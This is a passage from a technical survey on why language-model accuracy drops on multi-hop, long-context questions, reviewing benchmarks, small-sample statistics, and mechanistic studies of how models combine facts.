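Maekawa, Iso and Bhutani (2024), in *Holistic Reasoning with Long-Context LMs*, controlled context length and the amount of relevant information separately. Their benchmark, HoloBench, has 90 questions about databases on subjects such as flights, wine and football. Templates turn the database rows into sentences, and a database query calculates the correct answer from the rows in the context.

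The team lengthened the contexts from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens in two ways. In one version, the relevant text stayed at 2,000 tokens, so only irrelevant text was added. In the other, half of the context was always relevant, so the amount of evidence grew with the length. These are the scores of three models from 2024 and early 2025:

| Model | 4k | 64k, 2k relevant | 64k, half relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
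| Llama 3.1 405B | 64.0 | 44.8 | 30.2 |
| GPT-4o | 62.5 | 52.0 | 37.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66.2 | 53.0 | 48.2 |

All 14 models did worse at 64,000 tokens when half of the text was relevant. GPT-4o scored higher with 2,000 relevant tokens out of 64,000 (52.0) than with 8,000 out of 16,000 (45.3). Maekawa and colleagues conclude that the amount of relevant information matters more than context length.

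More relevant rows can also make the answer longer. For example, a question asking for every building with a large classroom has more correct answers when the context describes more classrooms. The larger drop may therefore come partly from having to write a longer list. Questions about a maximum or minimum, which usually have short answers, were easier than the others at every context length. Questions that require counting or adding became much harder as the context grew.

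GPT-4o did better with the relevant text at the end of the context or split between both ends, while Llama 3.1 405B scored about the same wherever the text was placed. A test that always puts the relevant text at the end could therefore favour GPT-4o.

Longer inputs can reduce performance even without distractors. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that the performance of five models fell by between 13.9% and 85% as inputs grew, although the models could find all the relevant information. Moving the evidence to just before the question didn't prevent the fall. Keeping the evidence together did restore most of the lost accuracy in the SKA-Bench graph results, but those contexts had fewer than 3,000 tokens, and the 2025 paper also tested mathematics and programming.

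Testing three versions of each question can separate the effect of context length from the effect of distractors. The first version contains only the required units, the second adds unrelated text, and the third replaces that text with the same amount of on-topic distractors. The difference between the first two scores estimates the effect of length, and the difference between the last two estimates the effect of distraction.

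*Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) tests every combination of four context lengths, ten evidence positions, four levels of distractor similarity and four question types. It has five examples of each combination, or 3,200 in total. Five examples are too few to judge any one combination, but each context length has 800, balanced across the other settings.

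### Settings to fix and report

A tester who wants to compare questions by the number of facts they need should fix these settings and publish them with the scores:

- the measured number of tokens in each group of questions, as well as the target
- the number of distractors, their source, their typical length, and how the tester checked that they don't give the answer
- the positions of the first and last required units, or the average dispersion for each number of units
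- the random seeds, with at least two orders for every question
- the labels and separators between units
- the questions that ran in each condition, with the main comparison limited to those that ran in all of them
- the exact wording of any refusal test, and how often the model refuses when the evidence is there

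## Measuring accuracy from two required facts to more than four

Language models are usually less accurate on questions that require more facts. The size of the decline is much less certain, because questions that need many facts tend to differ from simpler ones in other ways.

Liu and colleagues measured the decline in SKA-Bench by grouping questions by whether they required two, three, four, or more than four units. F1 tended to fall as the number rose. The fall was steepest for graphs, with or without text, and least noticeable for tables. Most models also did much worse on mixed sources when they had to combine more units. But DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o still did fairly well on table-and-text questions that required more than four units, while smaller models such as TableGPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B struggled with them. All eight models date from 2024 or early 2025.

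### Extra facts in graphs and in tables

Liu and colleagues attribute the steeper fall in accuracy on graphs to distractors that resemble the required triples. The order of the evidence may also have contributed. They shuffled the triples but not the table rows, and shuffling scatters the required triples more widely when there are more of them.

An extra required unit also means something different in each source. The graph questions average almost two answers each, so an extra triple often just adds another answer, as with Guatemala's neighbours. A model that misses one of the four neighbours still gets an F1 of 0.86. The table questions average only 1.10 answers, and an extra row is often one more thing to count or compare, as in a question about how many of a festival's themes refer to "culture". A model that misses one row there gets the total wrong and scores zero.

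The number of answers can therefore hide a decline or create one, depending on the score. Suppose a model finds each correct answer with a probability of 0.9 and never adds a wrong one:

| Answers per question | Average F1 | Complete answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.94 | 66% |

The model is equally good at finding a single fact in both rows. It seems slightly better on the longer questions when scored by F1, because it usually earns partial credit, but much worse when scored by complete answers, because it must find all four facts (0.9⁴ = 0.66).

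### At most 29 questions

The good results of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o on tables with text come from a small group of questions. Readers can work out the group's maximum size even without a count from Liu and colleagues. The 198 table-and-text questions require an average of 1.17 rows and 1.28 passages, or 2.45 units in total. Each question requires at least two units because it must use both sources.

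1. If every question needed exactly two units, the total would be 198 × 2 = 396.
2. The actual total is about 198 × 2.45 = 485, which leaves 89 extra units.
3. A question that needs more than four units needs at least five, so it uses at least three of the extra units.
4. Since 89 / 3 = 29.7, at most 29 questions can need more than four.

Rounding in the published averages could raise the limit to 30. But the group can be this large only if no question needs three or four units. If 30 questions needed three units and 15 needed four, they would account for 60 of the 89 extra units, leaving enough for at most nine questions that need more than four.

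Nearly all of these questions have a single answer, so a model usually gets either full marks or nothing on each. DeepSeek-R1's F1 on all 198 questions was 57.6. For a group of 29 questions with the same average, the 95% margin of error would be about 18 points, and for a group of nine, about 32. DeepSeek-R1 may well have kept its accuracy on the hardest questions, but there are too few of them to rule out a large fall.

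### Finance questions with two to five hops

More recent models also become less accurate as questions require more facts. For *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) wrote fictional financial documents, including credit memos, meeting minutes and investment mandates (the rules that a fund must follow). When designing the test, Sánchez assigned each of the 41 questions between two and five "declared hops", or linked look-ups.

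Six leading models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Zhipu, Alibaba, Google and Meta, answered every question three times. They worked as agents, using tools to search and read the files. In one condition the folder held only the documents needed for the answer, and in the other it also held irrelevant ones. These are the average percentages of correct answers, with the lowest and highest model in brackets:

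| Declared hops | Questions | Needed documents only | Full folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 100 (100–100) | 97.2 (91.7–100) |
| 3 | 9 | 92.5 (84.6–96.3) | 79.6 (70.4–88.9) |
| 4 | 17 | 84.5 (76.5–90.2) | 70.5 (66.7–74.5) |
| 5 | 7 | 66.3 (55.0–85.7) | 57.1 (38.1–71.4) |

When given only the documents they needed, all the models answered every two-hop question correctly, but about a third of the five-hop answers were wrong. Irrelevant documents therefore can't explain the whole decline, although the models still had to open the files and find the right lines.

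The full folder lowered accuracy by 13 to 14 points at three and four hops. Some of this loss may come from the search budget, because a model that used it up had to answer with what it had found. This happened for 20% of the full-folder answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, which was right 44% of the time in these cases and 88% of the time otherwise. If questions with more hops take more searching, the budget would lower their scores the most.

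### What seven questions can show

In the full folder, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 68.0% on the four-hop questions and 71.4% on the five-hop ones. This difference is not good evidence that the model is more accurate on longer chains, because only seven questions have five declared hops and each changes the five-hop score by about 14 percentage points.

A score of 71.4% is the same as five right out of seven. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives a range of true success rates that are consistent with such a result. If p is the share of correct answers, n is the number of questions and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, then:

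Interval = (p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 5/7 and n = 7, this is (0.989 ± 0.433) / 1.549, which gives a range from about 36% to 92%. A score of five out of seven could therefore come from a model that fails most five-hop questions or from one that rarely fails them.

Each model answered every question three times, which makes 21 answers in the five-hop group. These answers are not independent, because a model that fails a question once is likely to fail it again. Treating them as 21 different questions would make the interval too narrow, at 50% to 86%. Sánchez therefore resamples whole questions when comparing the two folders.

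The average across the six models is less reliable than an average of six independent results, because all six models answered the same seven questions and tended to fail on the same ones. A single badly written question could lower every model's score.

Sánchez found flaws in three of the 41 questions. Two conflicted with their own source documents, and the third had a reference answer with a detail that the question didn't ask for. Without the two that conflicted with their sources, the loss from using the full folder was statistically clear for only two of the six models.

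The scoring program was also too strict in places. For example, it rejected "$8.4M" when the reference was "$8.4 million". Accepting equivalents like this changed 46 of nearly 1,500 answers from wrong to right, all on ten questions. If most of those ten questions had many hops, strict marking would explain part of the decline in accuracy.

### Declared and actual hops

The hop labels in this test are uncertain too. Sánchez checked that no question spells out its own steps, but not that each question needs all of its declared hops. The paper includes an unverified outline of the likely chain for every question. Sánchez counts five hops for a question whose outline has three stages: finding an old investment, discovering that a restructuring cancelled it, and naming its replacement. Another question's outline also has three stages, going from a price quote to a filed document to an interest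 rate, but Sánchez counts three hops for it.

A hop can also be hard for reasons unrelated to reasoning. Sánchez gave six of the models a separate quiz on images of charts and tables. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 67.6% of the one-hop questions right and 92.6% of the two-hop ones. The other five got every one-hop question right and between 91% and 96% of the two-hop ones.

### Large benchmarks with few long chains

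*VAKRA* (Naik, Murthi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that answer questions by calling software functions that look up data in a database. The best model, GPT-5.5, completed 70.4% of the tasks that needed one call and 52.4% of the multi-hop tasks, in which the result of one call determines the next. Most models lost more than half their accuracy as the chains of calls grew longer.

The 869 multi-hop questions are supposed to need two to five steps, but they average only 2.04 calls. If each needs at least two calls, fewer than 40 can need three or more, by the same calculation used for SKA-Bench. That number could be higher if some questions need only one call, which is possible because the team's question-generation method also produced some one-hop chains.

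Accuracy also fell for reasons other than the number of calls. GPT-5.5 completed 26.0% of the questions that could require documents as well as databases, although these averaged only 1.34 calls. Some of these questions had rules about which sources the agent could use, but even without such rules it completed only 31.9%. The agents also had to search for the right documents. *LakeQA* (2026) makes this search harder by spreading the evidence over about 40 million files.

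### Chains of up to six facts

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) avoided small groups by collecting 200 chains of Wikidata facts for each length from one to six hops. For example, a two-hop question asks in what year the director of *Jaws* was born, which requires the director's name and then the year.

The design removes several of the problems described above. Every relation has a single answer, so longer questions don't have longer lists of answers. The team also discarded chains with shortcuts, such as a direct Wikidata link between two things that should be several steps apart. The number of hops therefore equals the number of required units.

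The researchers tested 15 open models with reasoning turned off, so the models had to answer immediately instead of writing out their steps. They supplied the facts in three ways:

- **Prompt only.** The prompt gave the facts with invented names, so memory was no help. It also contained 16 decoy chains with the same relations.
- **Memory only.** The prompt gave no facts. The team used a chain only if the model had correctly answered a separate question about each of its facts.
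- **Prompt and memory.** The prompt gave the facts with their real names, along with 16 real decoy chains.

The paper gives detailed results for models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families. When the facts appeared only in the prompt, all three answered at least 94% of the questions correctly up to three hops. Kimi then fell from 99% at three hops to 81% at four, 58% at five and 29% at six. DeepSeek did no better than chance at five hops, and neither did Nemotron at six. A constant error rate per hop would not explain Kimi's fall, because 99% at three hops would then imply about 98% at six.

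With the facts only in memory, the models got 37% to 64% of two-hop questions right and at most 12% at four or more hops, although they had learned every fact. Combining prompt and memory worked best, with 36% to 71% correct at six hops, compared with 4% to 29% for the prompt alone and 2% to 6% for memory alone.

Even this design leaves some differences between short and long questions. If each decoy chain is as long as the real one, the prompt grows from 34 facts for two hops to 102 for six, though even the longer prompt is short by current standards.

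The memory-only test has a different problem, because a longer chain is more likely to include a fact the model can't recall. If the model can recall 90% of the facts, about 81% of the two-hop chains would remain, but only 53% of the six-hop ones. The long chains that remain are probably about more famous people and things.

The results are also weak evidence of how a model would do if it could work through the chain in writing. Sánchez's agents, which could look up one fact at a time, still got about two-thirds of the five-hop questions right when they had only the needed documents.

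### Two hops can be easy or hard

Detkov and colleagues also tested the models on random graphs of 50 to 60 points. Each point had a two-letter label and, on average, three links to other points. The prompt listed all the links. These are the percentages of correct answers at different distances from a starting point:

| Task | One link away | Two links away |
|---|---|---|
| Name one point | 99–100 | 9–40 |
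| Count the points | 43–69 | 16 or less |
| List every point | 71–100 | 12 or less |

About eight points in such a graph are exactly two links from the start, so a random guess would name one of them about 15% of the time, and some models did no better.

The same models answered every two-hop Wikidata question correctly when the facts were in the prompt. The random graph is harder partly because it has no relation names to follow and because a point two links away doesn't count if it is also directly linked to the start. Comparing a two-hop score from one test with a three-hop score from another therefore doesn't show how much accuracy falls with an extra hop.

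### Deep and broad questions

A question can require more facts because it has a longer chain or more parallel parts. SPARTA, the table-and-text benchmark by Park and colleagues, distinguishes between the two. Its deep queries nest each inner query inside the previous one, so the system must solve them in sequence, while its broad queries place the inner queries side by side, so the system can solve them in any order.

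Park and colleagues tested two systems. ODYSSEY links table cells and documents in a graph that a language model then explores. HProPro has the model write a program to find the answer. The table shows how much of their F1 they lost when the number of inner queries rose from one to three:

| Arrangement of the three inner queries | HProPro | ODYSSEY |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 25.2% | 27.5% |
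| One inside another | 47.2% | 49.9% |

These losses are relative, so a system with an F1 of 40 on questions with one inner query would fall to about 30 if it lost 25.2%, and to about 21 if it lost 47.2%. Both arrangements have three inner queries, so the result is good evidence that chained queries are harder than the same number of parallel ones.

The comparison between deep and broad questions is not conclusive, because the type of inner query also matters. HProPro with GPT-5 had an F1 of 40.0 on questions where an inner query just produced a list to check against. Its F1 was 33.7 when an inner query calculated something, such as an average, 30.8 when the result depended on the row being checked, and 25.6 when both were true. If deep questions contain more of the difficult types than broad ones do, that accounts for part of the difference in scores.

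Needing text could have a similar effect. HProPro's F1 was 45.2 on questions that needed only tables and 16.3 on those that also needed text. ODYSSEY's F1 scores were 39.2 and 28.6. A query with more parts is more likely to need at least one fact that appears only in the text, so a fair test of depth would use the same number of facts from text in every group.

### Longer questions from a different dataset

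Several of these problems can combine, as in Canedo's Wikidata experiment, where F1 with a graph extract fell from 0.823 at one hop to 0.208 at four. The shorter and longer questions came from different datasets, so the effect of additional hops can't be separated from any difference between the datasets.

Canedo reports large differences:

| | LC-QuAD 2.0 | QALD-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Hops | 1–2 | 3 or more |
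| Average answers per question | 3.12 | 7.70 |
| F1 with the graph | 0.710 | 0.270 |
| F1 from memory, without the graph | 0.231 | 0.427 |

When the models had no graph and could answer freely from memory, they did better on the questions with more hops. Those questions are therefore not harder in every respect, and the models may have memorized more facts about the subjects those questions cover.

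Many of the longer questions aren't chains either. Canedo counted hops as the number of relations in the database query. Of the 43 questions with three or more hops, only 11 are plain chains. Another ten place at least three conditions on the same thing, which makes them closer to parallel questions. In 17, the query can follow the same relation any number of times, such as from a category to broader and broader categories. The other five are mixtures.

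The missing evidence may be the most serious problem, because it becomes more common with each hop. Leaving out questions that ask for a count, these are the numbers of extracts that contained every answer:

| Hops | F1, all questions | Extracts with every answer | F1 divided by share of complete extracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.823 | 46 of 46 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.567 | 30 of 36 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.311 | 11 of 23 | 0.65 |
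| 4 | 0.208 | 4 of 11 | 0.57 |

The last column is a rough estimate of what the models scored when the extract was complete. It assumes they scored zero on incomplete extracts and about as well on counting questions as on the others. Under these assumptions, F1 falls from 0.82 to 0.57 instead of to 0.21, so missing evidence could account for more than half of the apparent decline. The real effect of missing evidence is probably smaller, because models can still earn partial credit with an incomplete extract.

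In three of the 11 complete extracts at three hops, the answer appeared but no path led to it from the thing the question asked about, so a model told to use only the supplied facts could not have reached it by reasoning.

### A cleaner comparison

A tester can avoid most of these problems by keeping the context the same and changing only the question. The Middlesbrough question, for instance, can have a shorter and a longer version:

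| Required units | Question |
|---|---|
| 1 | How many goals did Bryan Robson score for West Bromwich Albion? |
| 2 | How many goals did the man who became Middlesbrough's player-manager in 1994 score for West Bromwich Albion? |
| 3 | How many goals did the man who became player-manager in 1994 of the club that now plays at the Riverside Stadium score for West Bromwich Albion? |

A fourth fact could identify the stadium without naming it, and a fifth could identify the place where it stands. Every version has the same answer, and every prompt contains all the facts needed for the longest version, so the context length, the sources and the number of answers stay the same. Facts that a shorter version doesn't need become distractors. The tester should still run each version with the facts in several random orders, because the required facts may be closer together in the shorter versions.

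This design measures the effect of a longer chain. To measure breadth, the tester would need a second set of questions with parallel conditions, each ruling out a different wrong candidate. Otherwise the extra conditions would make no difference, as in the question about Alta Verapaz.

The tester should then delete each required fact in turn to check that the model needs it. Tao and colleagues showed that questions can pass this test and still be answerable. They rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions with invented names and complete paths to wrong answers, and the necessity rate (the share of deletions that made a difference) rose from 27.4% to 94.4%. With the full context, the three models still answered between 68.5% and 83.5% of the questions correctly. Their wrong answers were usually those at the end of the false paths.

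A test that also compares graphs, tables and text should include questions at each number of required facts for each type of source. *Weaving Multi-Source Evidence for Biomedical Reasoning* (2026) describes a benchmark of 10,045 cases that varies the type of source and the kind of reasoning instead of the number of facts. The evidence comes from a graph, documents, the web or a mixture, and the reasoning may involve following a long path, finding what several clues have in common, or counting.

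The number of questions needed in each group depends on how small a decline the tester wants to detect. For a model that gets about 80% right, a five-point margin of error requires 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05², or about 246 questions. A ten-point margin requires about 62. Using several versions of the same question reduces the number needed to measure a decline, because each question's general difficulty affects all its versions.

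The tester should calculate the margin of error from the number of questions, not the number of repeated runs. The published results should include the number of questions in each group, the average number of answers, the share of complete answers, and F1.

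## Finding out why accuracy falls

Accuracy could fall as questions need more facts simply because each step is another chance to go wrong. Researchers have also proposed that a model can process only a limited amount of information in one response, and that distractors disrupt how it looks up facts. These explanations predict different patterns of errors, so testers can compare them with real scores.

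### Compounding error

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and errors at different steps are independent, it gets all k steps right with probability pᵏ. At p = 0.95, that is about 90% for two steps and 74% for six. The decline is gradual because each extra step reduces accuracy by 5% of its current value.

Kimi's scores on the Wikidata chains by Detkov and colleagues, with the facts in the prompt and reasoning turned off, fall much faster:

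| Hops | Score if p = 0.95 | Kimi's score | p needed to give Kimi's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 99% | 0.997 |
| 4 | 81% | 81% | 0.949 |
| 5 | 77% | 58% | 0.897 |
| 6 | 74% | 29% | 0.814 |

Kimi lost 18% of its score between three and four hops, 28% between four and five, and half between five and six. No constant per-step reliability p produces this pattern, so each step must be less reliable in longer chains. The longer prompts may contribute. Kimi also had to complete every step before writing its first word, which may not allow enough computation for a long chain.

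Accuracy does not always fall as questions require more hops. Zhu (2026), in *Profile-Graph Memory for LLM Agents*, wrote 1,000 questions about people in invented conversations. Given only the evidence it needed, GPT-4o-mini answered 97.6% of the one-hop questions correctly. Its score rose from 78.8% at two hops to 88.3% at five, whereas compounding the one-hop error rate would have lowered it from 95% to 89%.

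The long chains may have been easier than their length suggests, because each of Zhu's social networks has only four or five people, so a five-hop chain has to pass through someone twice. The model's caution also lowered its scores. Prompting it to commit to an answer raised its overall accuracy from 87.2% to 95.5%, which removed about two-thirds of the errors.

### A limit on what one response can carry

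Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning* that a single response can carry only limited information, and that accuracy collapses when a question requires more. Their argument uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Eight equally likely answers have an entropy of 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the right one.

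Let D be the demand, which is the entropy of the answer A once the question Q and the context C are known, written H(A|Q,C). Let R be the entropy of the model's response, which Wan and colleagues treat as its capacity. The limit on accuracy follows in four steps:

1. A response can't remove more uncertainty than its own entropy. At least D − R bits of uncertainty about the answer therefore remain after it.
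2. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how much uncertainty can remain if answers are rarely wrong. With N possible answers and an error rate of e, the limit is h(e) + e log₂(N − 1) bits. The first term is the uncertainty about whether the response is wrong, which is never more than 1 bit. The second is the uncertainty about which other answer is right when it is.
3. Together, and with slightly larger round terms, these give D − R ≤ 1 + e log₂ N.
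4. If all N answers are equally likely, log₂ N equals D. Replacing it and solving for accuracy, 1 − e, gives:

Accuracy ≤ (R + 1) / D

With a capacity of 200 bits, the formula allows 100% accuracy up to a demand of 201 bits. At a demand of 400 bits, it allows at most 201/400, or about 50%. Wan and colleagues call the point where the limit drops below 100% an "accuracy cliff", but the limit falls gradually from there. A demand of 221 bits, 10% above that point, still allows 91%.

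To apply this to real questions, the team assumes that demand grows with the number of hops h and the context length L in tokens:

D = D₀ + aLgʰ⁻¹

Here D₀ is a fixed drop in accuracy, a is the drop per token of context, and g is the factor by which each extra hop multiplies the per-token drop. If g is 2, the context reduces accuracy eight times as much in a four-hop question as in a one-hop question.

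### When the context fixes the answer

The inequality is correct, but it doesn't apply to the questions it is meant to explain. Given Robson's biography and his row in the table, the only possible answer to the Middlesbrough question is 46, so H(A|Q,C) is zero. The same is true of any question whose context determines the answer, whatever its length or number of hops, so the formula allows 100% accuracy on all such questions.

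Wan and colleagues argue that many distractors of the right type leave the candidates almost equally plausible. That describes a reader who hasn't worked out the answer yet. Entropy measures the uncertainty that remains given the evidence, regardless of how much effort it takes to work through it. The answer to a long multiplication also has zero entropy given the numbers, but people still get it wrong. A similar theorem about readers with limited computing power might capture the idea, but this proof includes no such limit.

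The numbers are also far too large. A demand of 400 bits would require 2⁴⁰⁰ equally likely answers. If every token in a 10,000-token context were an equally likely answer, the demand would be log₂ 10,000, or about 13 bits. One token from a vocabulary of 150,000, roughly the size of Qwen3's, can carry 17 bits, and the models in the experiments could write up to 4,096 tokens.

### What the fitted curve shows

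The case for a capacity limit therefore depends on how well the demand formula fits real scores. Wan and colleagues generated 7,200 questions about fictional people and companies, with one to four hops and contexts of 500 to 10,000 tokens. They tested Qwen3 8B and 14B, both from 2025, and fitted the formula separately for each prompting method.

When Qwen3 14B reasoned step by step, the fitted curve differed from the model's 24 average scores by only 0.032 on average. This is good evidence that accuracy falls smoothly as contexts get longer and chains get deeper, and that each lowers accuracy more when the other increases, but it is weak evidence for a capacity limit.

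One reason is that the model can score above the maximum given by the curve. For direct answers, without written reasoning, the curve gives a maximum F1 of 0.49 on one-hop questions at 10,000 tokens, but the model scored 0.91.

The fit can't measure capacity either. Doubling D₀, a and R + 1 together leaves every predicted score unchanged, so many different capacities fit equally well. The published values of 131 for step-by-step reasoning and 99 for a majority vote over several attempts therefore don't show that one has more capacity than the other. For direct answers, the best value of g was 3, the highest the team tried, so a higher value may fit better.

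The program that built the contexts also gave four-hop questions 2.8 times as many similar distractors as one-hop questions, so the number of hops wasn't the only difference between them. An appendix states that removing distractors almost eliminates the effect of extra hops, but this statement seems to come from a misread label. The row of figures behind it is labelled "w/o D.", which elsewhere in the paper means "without decomposition", and its values match the scores for that version.

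### InfoQA answers one step per call

Wan and colleagues also built InfoQA, which splits a question over several calls to the model. It repeats three operations:

1. Ask the model for the first single-hop question, and have it answer that question from the context.
2. Rewrite the original question with the answer filled in.
3. Discard the reasoning and start again with the shorter question.

In the first call for the Middlesbrough question, the model has to find who became the club's player-manager in 1994. In the next, it only has to find how many goals Bryan Robson scored for West Bromwich Albion. The whole context is available in every call.

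These are F1 scores for Qwen3 14B:

| Hops | Context in tokens | Direct answer | Step by step | InfoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 500 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 8,000 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

On questions with two to four hops, InfoQA averaged 0.86, compared with 0.73 for step-by-step reasoning in one response. Extra calls alone don't explain the gain, because a majority vote over five step-by-step attempts reached only 0.75. Discarding earlier reasoning seems to help, since InfoQA fell to 0.78 when the team kept it in the prompt.

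The test of decomposition is less convincing. Without decomposition, InfoQA averaged 0.65, but it scored only 0.28 on one-hop questions at 10,000 tokens. One-hop questions have nothing to decompose, so removing decomposition must have damaged something else.

Accuracy still falls with InfoQA. If each of four steps were as accurate as a one-hop answer at 10,000 tokens, InfoQA would score about 0.96⁴ = 0.85, but it scores 0.30. The extra distractors may explain part of the gap. Wan and colleagues also found that the rewritten question sometimes lost a detail, such as a date, which caused errors in later steps. Without "1994", the Middlesbrough question could also refer to Steve McClaren.

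### How a transformer joins two facts

Most language models are transformers, which process a prompt through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from some tokens to others. To study how attention heads can combine two facts, Guo, Zhu and colleagues trained a tiny transformer with three layers and one head per layer (*How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, 2025). Every prompt contained five two-hop chains of symbols, and the model had to give the last symbol of one of them.

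Early in training, the model learned to tell the ends of chains from the middles, but it picked an end at random. After about 800 training steps, it suddenly began to find the right one. By then it worked like this:

1. In the first layer, the second item in each fact picks up a copy of the first, which ties the two together.
2. In the second layer, the question finds the fact that starts with its own item and copies the linking item.
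3. In the third layer, the linking item finds the next fact, which contains the answer.

For the Middlesbrough question, the second layer would retrieve Robson's name and the third his goals. A model that works this way needs k + 1 layers for a chain of k hops. Theoretical work had described a faster method, in which the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of hops, but the tiny model didn't learn it.

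Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, behaved like the tiny model early in its training. Adding one distractor chain halved the probability it gave to the right answer, as if it were guessing between the ends of the two chains. After training on 1,000 prompts with one distractor chain each, it could also handle prompts with four. Guo and colleagues conclude that it had learned to look up one fact after the other, but they inferred this from its answers without tracing its internal steps.

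Newer models have largely solved this version of the problem. When Detkov and colleagues tested models on two-hop questions with 16 decoy chains, every model answered every question correctly.

### Looking up one fact among many

Each hop depends on finding the right fact, which becomes harder in a long list. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied this in nine models with up to 72 billion parameters. In one prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the model must say what Tim loves. In another, Ann is second in the list and loves pie, and the model must say what she loves.

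The team copied the model's internal state at the end of the second prompt into its run on the first. The new answer reveals what that state contained:

- "Jam" means the model was looking for the second pair in the list.
- "Ale" means it was looking for Ann's partner.
- "Pie" means it already had a pointer to the answer itself.

In a longer test, with 20 groups of three items, Gemma 2 2B relied on position at the start and end of the list. In the middle, position alone accounted for only about 20% of its answers, and the other two cues became more important. Many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the indicated position. If a model made a similar error with a table, it would give the goals of a player a row or two away, so testers should record which row a wrong answer comes from.

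These look-ups seem to use only some of the model's layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the information for finding the right group builds up in layers 16 to 18. Large models have dozens of layers, which should be enough for six hops if any layer could perform any hop. If only a few layers can perform them, a model might handle three hops almost perfectly and then lose accuracy quickly as hops are added, as Kimi did. This explanation is a guess, because neither team examined Kimi's layers.

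Models may process facts from their own memory differently. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) traced two-hop answers through GPT-2 Large, a small and very old model, and found that early layers mostly retrieved the first fact while later ones seemed to combine facts. But *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that later items in a chain are often easier to detect inside a model than earlier ones, even in its first layers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) attributes second-hop failures to a mismatch across layers between how a model represents facts and how it reasons with them.

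### How irrelevant text interferes

*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examines distractors unrelated to the question. Putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" made five older models, with up to 8 billion parameters, less likely to continue with "Berlin". The information about Germany was still intact inside the models, but some attention heads had shifted part of their attention from the question to the irrelevant sentence and contributed less to the right answer.

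The team then stopped about ten attention heads, roughly 1% of each model's total, from reading the irrelevant text. Across four tasks, this recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to distraction, and the models could still use most of the helpful context, so distraction is partly separate from the ability to find evidence. However, these distractors were easy to recognise as irrelevant, and a more plausible one, such as a biography of the wrong Middlesbrough manager, may interfere differently.

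### Whether writing out the steps helps

A model that outputs "Bryan Robson" can use the name as input and start the next look-up from the first layer. In principle, the total number of hops is then no longer limited by how many fit into one pass through the layers.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested whether models use the steps they write. They gave two small Qwen3 models chains of two to six facts about made-up words, with 50 questions of each length, and had the models write out every step. The 4B model gave a correct and properly formatted answer to 224 of the 250 questions. Even if all 26 failures were on six-hop questions, it still got 48% of those right. Kimi, a far larger model, got 29% at six hops without writing out any steps, although the distractors in its questions may have been harder.

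The researchers then replaced the model's internal state at one written step with the state from a run in which that step had a different result. The 4B model's final answer changed to match in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they made the replacement at a random position. This share barely changed with the number of hops, but for the 1.7B model it fell from 68.4% at two hops to 29.7% at six, so on long chains that model's written steps do not reliably show how it reached its answers.

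Editing the text of a step changed the 4B model's answer more often, in 88.2% of cases. A tester who relies on text edits may therefore overestimate how much the original answer depended on the written reasoning.

In experiments by Wan and colleagues, writing out the reasoning step by step greatly reduced the drop in accuracy as hops increased, but only in short contexts. At 500 tokens, Qwen3 14B scored 1.00, 0.97 and 0.98 on two, three and four hops when it reasoned step by step, and 0.78, 0.70 and 0.26 when it answered directly. At 10,000 tokens, its step-by-step scores fell from 0.76 at two hops to 0.09 at four.

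Canedo found no benefit at all. Telling six models to think step by step and follow one connection at a time lowered F1 by 0.020 at two hops, 0.043 at three and 0.031 at four. Several differences could explain this:

- GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, two of the six models, already reason before answering, so the instruction had less to add.
- Many of the longer questions weren't chains, and most of the four-hop contexts lacked some of the answers. No amount of reasoning can recover a missing fact without using memory.
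- The losses are small, and the four-hop figure comes from only 12 questions.

Canedo also tried revealing the evidence hop by hop, giving each step only its own correct triples and the previous step's answer. This scored 0.520, compared with 0.578 for the full context and 0.604 for all the required triples at once. The loss therefore came from splitting up the evidence, since removing distractors alone raised the score. If one step returns three of four names, the next step can't recover the fourth. InfoQA splits the question but keeps the whole context, so later calls still have access to all the facts.

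Judging by these results, writing out the steps probably removes most of the decline in accuracy when the context is short and complete and the model wouldn't otherwise reason. But it doesn't make long chains reliable, since even Sánchez's agents got about a third of the five-hop questions wrong.

### Telling the causes apart

Neither an average score nor a breakdown of errors by number of hops shows whether a model lacked a fact, misread one, failed to join two, or gave a good answer that the scoring program rejected. Zhu sorted 199 errors made by a chatbot memory system into 11 lost details, 163 wrong paths through a chain and 25 refusals, but every lost detail was in a one-hop question and every wrong path was in a longer one. If the system followed a three-hop chain correctly and then misread the last fact, the error would apparently count as a wrong path.

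A tester can find the cause more directly by taking each wrong answer through these checks in order:

1. Read the response. If it says "forty-six" and the reference is "46", this is a grading error. Rescoring all the saved responses with a second program will show whether such errors affect the overall result.
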